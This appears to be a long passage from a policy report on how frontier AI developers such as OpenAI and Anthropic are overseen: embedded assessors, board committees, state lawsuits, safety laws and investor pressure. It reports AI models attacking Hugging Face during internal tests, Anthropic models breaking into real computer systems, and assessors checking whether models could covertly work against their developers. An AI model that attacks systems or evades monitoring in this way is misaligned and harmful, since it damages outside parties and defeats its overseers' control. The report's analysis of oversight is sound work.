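The Foundation could hire its own experts instead. In March 2026 it announced plans to spend at least $1 billion over the next year, and ten specialists at $1 million each would take at most 1 percent of that. They would need access to the company's internal records. OpenAI could object that every additional person with access is a security risk. That objection gets stronger as the number of people grows, but it is weak for a group of ten.

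Even these specialists would depend on colleagues being willing to talk to them. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety employees who had been involved in the Hugging Face investigation. The stated reason was improper sharing of information during work with outsiders, according to thezvi. They published a letter disputing the allegations against them, and OpenAI answered with an internal memo and a public statement, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). One of the three, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators who looked into the attack.

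Outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI had good cause. Either way, other employees now have a reason to say less to evaluators.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, protects some of these employees. It forbids developers to retaliate against staff who manage the most serious risks when they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to someone inside the company with the power to act. Telling an outside evaluator is riskier for them, because the law doesn't include evaluators among the protected recipients. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and share its reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. That is too slow for an emergency, since the entire period from the first agent messages to the attack on Hugging Face could fit between two quarterly reports.

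A company could give employees a direct line to the safety committee and promise to notify the committee before dismissing anyone who has used it. The committee could then hear from the employee and postpone the dismissal for a few weeks. It should not be able to block the dismissal, since some employees do leak secrets, and a person who expects to lose her job might file a report to protect herself.

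### The auditor and board committee in the White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. They agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

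If the companies keep their word, the accord will spread the idea of a safety committee well beyond the two companies that already have guardians. But a committee of Meta's directors could do little more than warn Mark Zuckerberg of a danger, because he could replace them if they tried to overrule him.

The auditor should look for places where the company has no controls, as well as examining the controls it has. OpenAI monitors its models' chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts, but it did not run those monitors on the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI says in its technical report that the safeguards in its products would have flagged the activity as unsafe. An auditor who checked only those products could therefore have reported no problems in June.

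### Embedded assessors

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who works inside a developer with access to internal systems and staff. OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4, but those groups usually saw little of the company beyond the model and did not always control what they published. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report (METR, 2026).

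METR also helped to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Three researchers spent six days on site. They had so much material to read that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's.

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic pledged to admit embedded evaluators with the kind of access its employees have, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. OpenAI announced its first agreements on 16 November. thezvi sets out the terms for each of the four organisations:

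| Assessor | What it examines | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would detect it | OpenAI chooses which staff it may interview |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success | The first phase covers only this run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
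| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | It works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that access may include saved versions of models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with the engineers responsible, depending on what each assessor needs. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. If they all work full-time, they will spend about 500 working days there in total, compared with 18 on site for the three people who investigated the attack. Transluce has only six weeks, but it and OpenAI plan to add about eight more in early 2027, when Transluce would also learn how test results affect decisions to release a model.

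Apollo has the most detailed rules on publication. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the removals affect its conclusions. It can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

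These rules are a clear improvement on the June evaluation. They would let readers see that something was missing, and a long list of deletions would make a company look bad.

The restrictions on access are harder to defend. OpenAI can withhold material from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property protection, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The assessors also don't get access to Slack, where employees discuss their work. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, the assessors must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with her, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

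Suppose one of the five reviewers in the eight-week case wanted to tell Apollo that managers had cut the tests short. Unless she was on the list, Apollo would have to alert the company she was worried about. She would probably keep quiet, especially after the October firings.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that conversations with employees help outsiders find their blind spots. She understood that only two of the four assessors could talk to employees. Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wants to "quietly walk back". Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but objected on thezvi that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety policies. He thought Goodfire's role looked like contract work and noted a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for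 more than $5 billion.

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes that outsiders analyse a developer's internal incidents and whether its agents could do serious harm undetected. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the assessment it agreed with METR is narrower than this proposal. But METR can set its own priorities within the run it examines, and OpenAI has provisionally agreed to a second, broader study of its monitoring.

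OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff not on the list. It linked the programme to the White House accord, which requires only independent assessments of safety controls. The terms probably meet that standard, but they fall well short of what Altman promised. An employee who could not read internal messages or speak freely to colleagues would struggle to do her job.

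Anthropic's pledge should be held to the same standard. Giving evaluators employee-level access would mean letting them read internal discussions and approach any employee without first telling a manager. If Anthropic chose the interviewees or could delete awkward findings, its programme would fall short too.

Both companies could reduce the conflict over secrecy by having assessors report to the safety committee as well as to the public. Committee members already handle confidential material, so the companies would have little reason to redact the committee's copy. At OpenAI, this would also give Kolter's committee expert help while it has no staff of its own, although most of that help would end after Apollo's four months.

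## Making the promises enforceable from outside

Sam Altman promised outside evaluators the same access to OpenAI as an employee, but Apollo Research can hold the company only to the narrower terms it signed. A promise constrains a company from outside when someone has standing to sue over it, can get evidence of a breach, and can ask a court for an order the company would rather avoid. Few people meet these conditions for most of the safety promises frontier developers have made.

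| Who can sue | What they must prove | What a court can order |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney general, under charity law | A charity's directors misused its assets or abandoned its purpose | Return of assets, removal of directors, a halt to a deal |
| Attorney general, under business law | The company misled people, broke the law or endangered the public | Changed practices, penalties, surrender of profits |
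| Attorney general, under an AI safety law | The company broke its own published safety framework | Penalties |
| Shareholders of a PBC | Directors failed to balance the three interests | Mainly orders to the company or its directors |
| Donors | Their gift carried a binding condition | Return of assets to the charity |
| Enforcers of a purpose trust | Trustees departed from the trust's purpose | New instructions or new trustees |
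| Securities regulators | The company misled investors about something important | Fines, corrected statements |
| Employees | The company punished them for a protected report | Reinstatement, compensation |

### How two states gained a say over OpenAI

A charity's beneficiaries are often too numerous or too vaguely defined to sue, so state attorneys general act for them. OpenAI's nonprofit was incorporated in Delaware, so that state's attorney general represents its beneficiaries, whom the Delaware Department of Justice described as "all of humanity". California has authority because OpenAI operates there. State law makes its attorney general the main supervisor of charitable trusts, including out-of-state nonprofits that do business or hold assets in California, according to the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025).

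Neither state needed an AI law to review the deal. Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, began her review in October 2024 and hired a financial adviser, Moelis, to analyse the deal. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described an investigation of a year and a half in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025).

OpenAI could have fought the states in court, but SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, could reportedly cut its planned investment by $10 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of 2025. A lawsuit that lasted into 2026 would have been expensive for OpenAI even if the states eventually lost.

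Most of that leverage disappeared when the deal closed. Bonta had agreed not to object on condition that OpenAI's information was complete and accurate, and he reserved all his rights. He could therefore try to reopen the matter if OpenAI had misled him, but a court would probably hesitate to reverse a restructuring after investors had spent a year buying shares in reliance on it. An attorney general should therefore settle every important term before the company gets its money.

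### Which terms a court could enforce

Under California's agreement with OpenAI, disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent. The agreement sets no penalty for a breach, so Bonta would presumably have to ask the court to order OpenAI to keep its promises.

That remedy suits terms that are easy to check, such as the number of directors who serve only on the OpenAI Foundation's board, but it is much less suited to the rule that directors may consider only the mission when deciding on safety and security. If OpenAI's board faced the eight-week case and launched on schedule, Bonta would have to prove that the directors had given weight to the $400 million. That would be hard, because the directors would be more likely to cite patients who needed the model sooner in their minutes.

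Bonta is entitled to 21 days' notice of major changes to the structure. The period doesn't begin until the notice contains every material fact, and he can hire experts at the Foundation's expense. But the agreement gives him no veto, so if he objected, he would have three weeks to prepare a court case. His first investigation of the company took eighteen months.

Bonta has better information than the public. OpenAI must send him the contract that gives the Safety and Security Committee its right of approval, and give him advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority. Senior managers must be available to meet his office every quarter, and some of the Foundation's directors must be available twice a year.

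An attorney general can also agree to weaker terms. Fried told Gioino that he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked for changes to the agreement because its structure was hurting its share sale. Voters elect the attorneys general of both states, and California has a financial interest in keeping OpenAI happy. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), AI companies there attracted $366 billion of venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and the money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. The first term in Bonta's agreement keeps OpenAI's headquarters in California. Requiring the attorneys general to publish any proposed amendment and invite comments before signing it would make it harder to weaken the terms quietly.

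### The first year's record

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain graded OpenAI on 20 terms of the restructuring agreements. It rated five as met, eight as presumably met, one as partly met, three as potentially breached, one as uncertain and two as too early to judge. The terms presumably met include the committee's contractual right of approval. Even lawyers who follow OpenAI closely could not confirm that this right was still in place.

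The three potential breaches concern the mission-only rule, the Foundation's resources and the independence of the company's directors. The critics' evidence for a breach of the mission-only rule is mainly the Hugging Face attack. This evidence is weak, because directors can make a careless decision without thinking about profit, and there may have been no director involved in the decisions. The complaint about resources is stronger, because nobody outside has found any staff who help the Foundation oversee the company.

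Paul Christiano's appointment to the Foundation's board alone has since met one of the two open terms, and a court could not require OpenAI to appoint more directors like him.

The critics disagree about whether OpenAI changed its mission. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had dropped the word "safely" from the mission statement in its latest tax filing, after including it in every earlier one. *OpenAI Report Card* treats this as removing safety from the mission. However, the agreements protect the wording in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, not its tax return, and Not For Private Gain marked that term as met. Fried also thought the deletion mattered little, because the Foundation keeps its powers over safety. A lawsuit over the missing word would probably fail.

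The other open term requires the company to publish a "fully public" report at least once a year that demonstrates progress toward its mission. It had not done so when Not For Private Gain checked in September, and no report seems to have appeared by mid-November, about three weeks after the first anniversary of the restructuring. The agreement sets no publication date, so OpenAI might dispute when the first report was due. It also lets the company choose the content, so OpenAI could fill the report with medical research and omit every delayed model. A better clause would set a date and list the facts to disclose, such as how often the committee met and what it stopped.

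The Foundation's published update is no substitute. In it, OpenAI lists the causes that will share the $1 billion or more planned for the year: curing diseases, the economic effects of AI, resilience to its risks, and community programmes. Not For Private Gain considers the causes suitable but the spending slow, because a private foundation with $200 billion would have to spend about $10 billion a year. OpenAI has said much more about the Foundation's giving than about its supervision of the company, the part the attorneys general bargained hardest for.

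### California's lawsuit

California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack on 16 November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, which apply to any business, and does not claim a breach of the restructuring agreements.

This choice makes sense. To show unfair competition, Bonta can argue that OpenAI told the public it tested dangerous models under strict control when it did not, and he needn't prove what any director was thinking. For public nuisance, he argues that unsafe testing threatens many people and that the potential harm outweighs the testing's social value.

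The complaint also suggests that Bonta has had poor access to information. It alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company has engaged constructively with his office (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). If Bonta is right, regular meetings with managers did not get him the documents he needed.

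The state wants each of the two named defendants to pay $2,500 per violation, according to IBTimes UK. OpenAI reported 80 losses of control. If the court counted each as a violation, the penalties would total $400,000, which the company in the eight-week case earns in about 80 minutes. If it instead counted each of the roughly 17,000 actions in the attack on Hugging Face, the total would be $85 million. One of the defendants is the Foundation, so part of any penalty could come from charitable funds.

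Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. This threat deters a company only if it expects to lose in court. In the eight-week case, launching on time is worth $320 million to the company after its own expected losses. If the only deterrent were the chance that a court would later take the $400 million, that chance would have to be at least 80 percent before waiting became cheaper. OpenAI's profit from an internal test is also hard to calculate. An order to change how it tests models would probably achieve more than either payment.

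### Musk's attempt to enforce a charitable promise

Elon Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years and sued it in February 2024 (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *Musk loses case against OpenAI*). He later withdrew that case and filed a new one in federal court in August. He accused Altman and Greg Brockman of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves by turning a charity into a business, and he accused Microsoft of helping them. He wanted the court to return more than $130 billion to the nonprofit, remove both men from their posts and unwind the restructuring.

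Donors who give money outright normally have no standing to enforce a charity's purpose, because that is the attorney general's job. A donor may have standing if the gift carried a binding condition, which can create a charitable trust. OpenAI argued that Musk's gifts came with no commitment to remain a nonprofit, and that he had pushed for a for-profit arm himself. He had also given the money through an intermediary. The case went to trial anyway and was decided on other grounds.

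On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued OpenAI too late. Their verdict was advisory, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. Musk had three years to sue for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to the Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. He sued in August 2024, so the cut-off dates were August 2021 and August 2022. Musk said he had understood the full extent of the change only in 2023, but the jury found that he had known of the conduct as early as 2021.

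Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* later reported a different appeal, by his company xAI in a trade secrets case.

The verdict did not decide whether OpenAI broke a promise to its donors or whether Musk's gifts had created an enforceable trust. It also does not limit the attorneys general, because they were not parties. Dan Ives, an analyst at Wedbush, said the worry about OpenAI's charitable mission was "mostly alleviated". That is reasonable as a comment on the risk to investors but wrong as a reading of the law.

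The time limit for suing is a serious obstacle to enforcing a mission. Companies often drift from a purpose over several years, as OpenAI did between its 2019 partnership and its 2025 restructuring. Donors have little evidence of harm at the first change, and by the time they have enough, it may be too late to sue. A gift agreement could reduce this problem by requiring the charity to confirm in writing every year that it is keeping its promises. A false confirmation might then count as a new breach with its own time limit.

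OpenAI's lawyer called the suit a "hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor". Musk does own a competitor, but few people without such an interest would pay for years of litigation against a company this size. His case also brought out much of what the public knows about OpenAI's governance, including Zico Kolter's testimony about the two delayed models and the list of Altman's investments, neither of which had been made public through the restructuring agreements.

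### Companies without a charity in control

Charity law gives no attorney general comparable power over Anthropic, because a purpose trust, not a charity, elects the company's directors. A purpose trust has no beneficiaries who can sue, so the trust document has to give somebody else the right to enforce it. Anthropic said in 2023 that the company could enforce it, and so could groups of shareholders who had held enough stock for long enough. But the trustees may need to resist the company and these shareholders, who have good reason to sue trustees who abuse their power but very little reason to sue trustees who let a dangerous launch go ahead. A trust for a frontier developer should also name an outside enforcer, such as a university or a safety research group, and set aside money for the enforcer's lawyers.

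Anthropic's stock market listing adds the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that protects investors, as an outside enforcer. If Anthropic misleads investors about its safety tests or its trust in a way that would have mattered to them, the SEC can act and shareholders can sue. But securities law doesn't prohibit dangerous decisions, so a company can comply by honestly warning investors that it may release risky models.

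Although OpenAI has not yet gone public, ten state attorneys general have already asked the SEC to examine Altman's business dealings, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, also demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic.

Employees can sue an employer that punishes them for a legally protected report, and under California's SB 53 they can recover their legal fees if they win. They cannot use such a lawsuit to stop the launch they reported. They contribute to enforcement mainly by providing evidence, which an attorney general may not be able to get any other way.

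### Turning a safety framework into a legal duty

Until 2026, a developer that broke its own safety policy in the United States mostly risked bad publicity. SB 53, which took effect that January, requires the largest developers to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must explain how they test for dangerous capabilities, decide whether safeguards are adequate, use outside evaluators, and manage risks from models they use internally. If a company breaks its framework or makes a materially misleading statement about following it, only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, which is up to $1 million per violation.

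New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows a similar approach, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Illinois's SB 315 likewise attaches penalties to a developer's published framework.

These laws make violations easier to prove, because an attorney general can compare the company's conduct with its own document instead of asking a court to decide how much risk is reasonable. If the company in the eight-week case had published a rule requiring the extra tests, launching without them would have been a violation, whatever the directors thought of the risk.

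The penalties are small, though. That company earns $1 million in less than three and a half hours, so it would launch and pay if money were the only consideration. An official finding that it had broken its own safety rules might worry its customers and insurers more. California also lets developers revise their frameworks, even to lower their standards, provided they publish material changes with their reasons within 30 days.

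### When the enforceable document promises less

A developer that faces penalties for breaking its promises has a reason to make fewer. Not For Private Gain alleges that OpenAI did this with its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, while keeping the stricter Preparedness Framework as a voluntary policy.

| Subject | Preparedness Framework (voluntary) | Frontier Governance Framework (penalties apply) |
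|---|---|---|
| A model reaches critical capability | OpenAI stops further development | No equivalent commitment |
| Outside testing | OpenAI works with third parties on evaluations and stress tests | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
| Decisions on thresholds and safeguards | The Safety Advisory Group is responsible | No equivalent assignment |
| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covered | Mostly outside its scope |

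Only the last difference is clearly relevant to the Hugging Face attack, since OpenAI was testing models internally. SB 53 requires a developer's framework to address catastrophic risks from internal use, but each developer decides how much to promise.

The timing gives the allegation some support. Earlier in 2026, critics had claimed that OpenAI violated California's AI safety law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without following the Preparedness Framework. A few months later, OpenAI had a narrower document for the law to apply to. But the timing does not establish why OpenAI wrote the narrower document, since a careful lawyer would advise any company to make binding commitments only when it is sure it can keep them. OpenAI also continued to follow the voluntary policy in at least one important case, when it paused some of its work on Astra.

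Bonta's lawsuit may narrow the gap between the two documents. He alleges that OpenAI did not follow its own internal policies while assuring the public that it had safeguards. If a court finds this misleading, a company could also face penalties for breaking a voluntary policy. That would help the public in the short run, but it would also give developers a reason to publish vaguer policies.

Legislators can prevent this by setting minimum terms for a framework, including rules for internal testing and a point at which development stops. *OpenAI Report Card* notes that after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI itself urged California's governor to strengthen SB 53 with shutdown controls and independent audits. A company that supports such rules could adopt them before any legislature acts, by filing its stricter policy under the law and requiring its mission guardian's consent to weaken it. The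 restructuring agreements do not mention the Preparedness Framework, so OpenAI can rewrite it without notifying either attorney general.

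## Withstanding investors, competitors and staff who own shares

OpenAI's stricter safety policy is voluntary, and a company can drop a voluntary policy when it becomes too expensive. Anthropic did something close to this in February 2026, when it gave up its promise to pause development whether or not its rivals did. The trustees who guard Anthropic's mission own no shares, so a pause would have cost them nothing. But guardians without a financial stake still feel commercial pressure, mainly because they know that a company can do little for its mission if it can't pay its bills, keep its staff and stay near the front of the field.

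### Where the pressure comes from

Frontier developers repeatedly raise money from investors. Anthropic (2026) raised $65 billion in May at a valuation of $965 billion, and its November listing brought in about $79.4 billion more, according to Hindustan Times. A guardian who insists on a delay just before a share sale may lower the price. Investors can exert this pressure without a vote by offering less. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that Anthropic's public benefit status could by itself lead some investors to discount the shares.

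Much of the money pays for computing power that Anthropic orders years in advance. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* puts these commitments at about $895.4 billion at the end of September. Anthropic can cancel some of the contracts, including one with SpaceX's AI unit worth up to $120.5 billion. But according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*, the first public prospectus listed minimum payments of $269.4 billion to Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which Anthropic largely owes however little capacity it uses. "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference," Anthropic wrote in an earlier draft, quoted in CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. Delaying a launch therefore reduces Anthropic's income without reducing these minimum payments.

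Suppliers have other kinds of leverage too. Amazon sells Anthropic computing power, distributes its models and builds competing ones. Its stake in Anthropic was worth about $74 billion on paper in April, according to Fortune (2026). Those shares carry no general vote, but Anthropic has good reason to keep Amazon happy when it is short of chips.

Customers can leave more easily than suppliers. About 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay by use, so they can spend less without cancelling anything. Five customers provided roughly a quarter of revenue in the first nine months, according to Muppidi and Hirsch, in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business*. Observer's *Dario Amodei’s Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026) argues that several models can do most business tasks equally well, so customers will choose the cheapest.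 The research institute Epoch AI estimates that freely downloadable models trail the best closed ones by only about four months, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. An eight-week delay would use up about half of that lead.

Some ethical choices cost a company money every day and don't involve a product release. Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7 percent of its $33.24 billion revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers it later found to be breaking its rules. The company keeps earning from these customers while it investigates them, so stricter enforcement would cost it sales. A committee that can only stop releases would have no say in how strictly the company enforces its rules.

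Staff who own shares can lose savings if a delay lowers the share price. Anthropic had 1.77 billion stock options outstanding before its listing, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. The shares rose to about $111 on their first day, so each 1 percent fall from there would cost option holders around $2 billion on paper. If the company's 5,300 employees held all the options, that would average about $370,000 each. Founders and former staff probably hold some, so the true average is lower, but it would still be a large loss for an ordinary employee.

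The belief that a pause only hands the lead to a rival may be the hardest pressure for a guardian to resist, because it lets managers defend a launch as serving the mission. In the eight-week case, the chief executive expected a competitor to release something similar within the month. If an attacker could use either model for the same attack, waiting would prevent less harm. At a 50 percent chance that the rival's model would lead to the same disaster anyway, the delay would prevent $400 million of expected damage, equal to its cost, instead of $800 million. But if each model made different attacks possible, the rival's launch would add to the danger, and the delay would still prevent $800 million of expected damage. A safety committee should ask managers which of these they expect and what evidence they have.

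### What eight weeks would cost Anthropic

Anthropic's amended prospectus reports third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion, slightly more than the $16.8 billion first reported in the press. Over the quarter's 92 days, this is about $1.29 billion a week, or $10.3 billion in eight weeks. A delay would not cost the company all of this, because customers could still use its existing models. More than 80 percent of the quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old, but this doesn't show how many customers would leave during a delay, so the calculation has to assume what share would.

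It also assumes that the lost sales never return and that Anthropic saves the cost of serving the missing customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that about 85 cents of each dollar remained after serving costs in the first half of 2026. This gives:

lost profit = $1.29 billion × 8 × share of revenue lost × 0.85

The table compares the result with $3 million, the largest fine for a repeat violation under New York's RAISE Act, and with Anthropic's commitments to buy chips and servers. According to Yeni Şafak, Anthropic has committed at least $417 billion since late 2025, which it must pay however its business performs.

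| Share of revenue lost for eight weeks | Lost revenue | Lost profit | Compared with a $3 million fine | Compared with $417 billion of fixed commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | $0.52 billion | $0.44 billion | About 150 times | 0.1 percent |
| 10 percent | $1.03 billion | $0.88 billion | About 290 times | 0.2 percent |
| 25 percent | $2.58 billion | $2.19 billion | About 730 times | 0.5 percent |

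Even the lowest estimate is slightly above the $400 million in the hypothetical case. The $3 million fine hardly affects the decision, since Anthropic takes in that much about every 23 minutes.

Anthropic's fixed commitments are far larger than the cost of a delay, but they do not make one delay unaffordable. About $70 billion of them falls due within twelve months. Anthropic had roughly $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and with the proceeds of the listing it could cover those payments three times over.

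The longer-term bills are more worrying. About $447.5 billion falls due before December 2030, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3*. That is around $107 billion a year, while revenue at the third-quarter pace is only $68 billion. Anthropic's revenue therefore has to grow by more than half just to match these commitments, before the company pays its staff. Anthropic warned in its filing that slower growth could strain its finances and raise the risk of default, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. A guardian could safely insist on one eight-week delay, but managers could reasonably object to a delay for every model.

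The table may overstate the loss. Some customers would buy later, and Anthropic had more demand than it could serve in the third quarter, so it could probably sell some of the unused capacity to others. But the table leaves out the share price. The company was worth around $2 trillion after its first day of trading, so a 1 percent fall would cut its value by $20 billion, more than 20 times the lost profit in the middle row. Investors could easily cause a fall of that size if they took the delay as a sign that Anthropic was falling behind.

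### The theory that companies drift away from their missions

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales coined the term "amoral drift" for the tendency of listed companies to give up their social commitments over time. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, explains their argument and applies it to OpenAI and Anthropic.

The argument starts with a buyer who offers to take over a responsible company and make it more profitable by doing something harmful. Suppose a shareholder owns 1,000 shares, and the offer is $10 a share above the market price. She would give up $50,000 to avoid being responsible for the harm. But if there is only a one in 10,000 chance that her shares will decide the outcome, her concern counts for just $5 against a gain of $10,000, so she sells. If the other shareholders reason the same way, the takeover succeeds even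 though most of them dislike it. Directors who want to keep their jobs expect this and make the harmful change themselves.

Hart and Zingales suggested protecting the board from shareholders, for example with unequal voting rights or a board like a charitable foundation's. OpenAI and Anthropic both did something similar. The Harvard chapter argues that they should have guarded instead against employees and suppliers with large holdings. It calls these groups "superstakeholders" because they want profit as much as any investor does and can also cripple the company by withdrawing their labour or computing power.

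Owning shares also changes how much risk employees want to take. Suppose a launch has a 90 percent chance of raising the share price by a tenth and a 10 percent chance of halving it. An employee with $5 million in shares gains $200,000 on average, so she has a reason to favour the launch. A colleague who receives only a salary gains nothing if it succeeds and may lose her job if it fails. Startups usually pay in shares because they lack the cash to hire scarce experts, so someone designing a company's governance cannot simply ban the practice.

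The chapter offers this idea as a speculative explanation of why OpenAI's staff and Microsoft defeated the board in November 2023. The idea fits what happened, but the staff's loyalty to Sam Altman could also explain it.

As one remedy, the chapter considers giving employees more shares if the company meets safety goals over, say, three years. The goals are hard to measure, and whoever measures them gains power over everyone's pay, so it suggests an outside referee similar to Anthropic's trust. Some dangers would take longer than three years to appear. Bonuses for a clean record also give staff a reason not to report incidents. A safer version would reward people for finding and reporting failures.

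Another remedy is a low-interest loan that converts into shares if the company abandons its mission. The new shares would dilute everyone else's holding, so shareholders and staff would lose money by pushing the company to abandon the mission. According to the chapter, private companies were unlikely to find enough lenders willing to accept a low return for a good cause. As a listed company, Anthropic can now ask the general public, so it has a better chance of finding them.

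Roberto Tallarita, the Harvard law professor who first applied the theory of drift to AI companies, is more pessimistic about internal remedies. *Avoiding AI catastrophe is 'beyond corporate governance'* (Hinks, 2023) reports his view that governments will have to deal with catastrophic risks, because a board would be too late once AI became uncontrollable. This is a good reason not to rely on corporate structures alone. But the decision in the eight-week case is made before anyone has lost control, when a board can still make a difference.

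### What companies did when promises became expensive

OpenAI's conversion is the clearest case of investors setting the terms. Investors who put in $6.6 billion in October 2024 could reportedly ask for their money back if the company did not restructure within two years, and SoftBank's later deadline added to the pressure. Outside pressure also limited the conversion, since the two attorneys general, rather than the nonprofit's directors, stopped the original plan.

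Anthropic changed a policy rather than a legal structure. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, required stronger safeguards for more dangerous capabilities, and the company promised not to go ahead without them. It had already loosened part of the policy by May 2025. The original version committed Anthropic to defining its fourth safety level, including the warning signs that a model was approaching it, before reaching the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found that the company released Claude Opus 4 under third-level protections without having published those detailed warning signs. Anthropic replied that the 2023 text was outdated and that its current policy did define the capabilities that would trigger the fourth level.

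The February 2026 rewrite went much further. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause development for lack of adequate safeguards unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The company will therefore consider pausing only when it can do so with relatively little risk of falling behind.

There is a respectable argument for the change. If Anthropic paused while less careful companies carried on, the public might face the same dangers with less safety research. Withdrawing a promise is also more honest than keeping it on paper and breaking it. However, the original promise was meant for exactly this situation, since a company only needs a written commitment to pause when it would lose something by pausing. Anthropic's managers and board decided on the change. Earlier versions of the policy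 required the board to consult the trust about changes, but the trust could not block them, and the directors it had chosen were not yet a majority of the board.

Events in the following months suggest the opposite. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks after its models attacked Hugging Face. In September it again paused training of its most capable models, and the Associated Press reported that it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. It also held back a new model that had done badly in safety tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). OpenAI had planned to release that model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October.

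Anthropic delayed the initial training of a new frontier model by more than a month to improve its protection against theft. It had also suspended some hacking tests and riskier training exercises after four of its models broke into real computer systems. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that the company warned investors such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors.

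These decisions are evidence that a frontier developer will not always put speed first. A month's delay in training can postpone a model's release by a month, which matters to a company that earns most of its money from recent models. But the companies also had commercial reasons to stop. A thief who copied Anthropic's model would take the company's most valuable asset, and few businesses want to buy a model that goes beyond its instructions. Anthropic was also short of computing power, so it may have been able to use some of the idle training capacity to serve customers.

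Press accounts attribute the pauses to the companies themselves, not to the Safety and Security Committee or the Long-Term Benefit Trust. OpenAI's managers also faced outside pressure because the attack on Hugging Face was already public. The committee may have privately asked for some of these pauses. On the public evidence, managers can pause when faced with both danger and embarrassment, but it is still unclear whether either body can make them pause when they don't want to.

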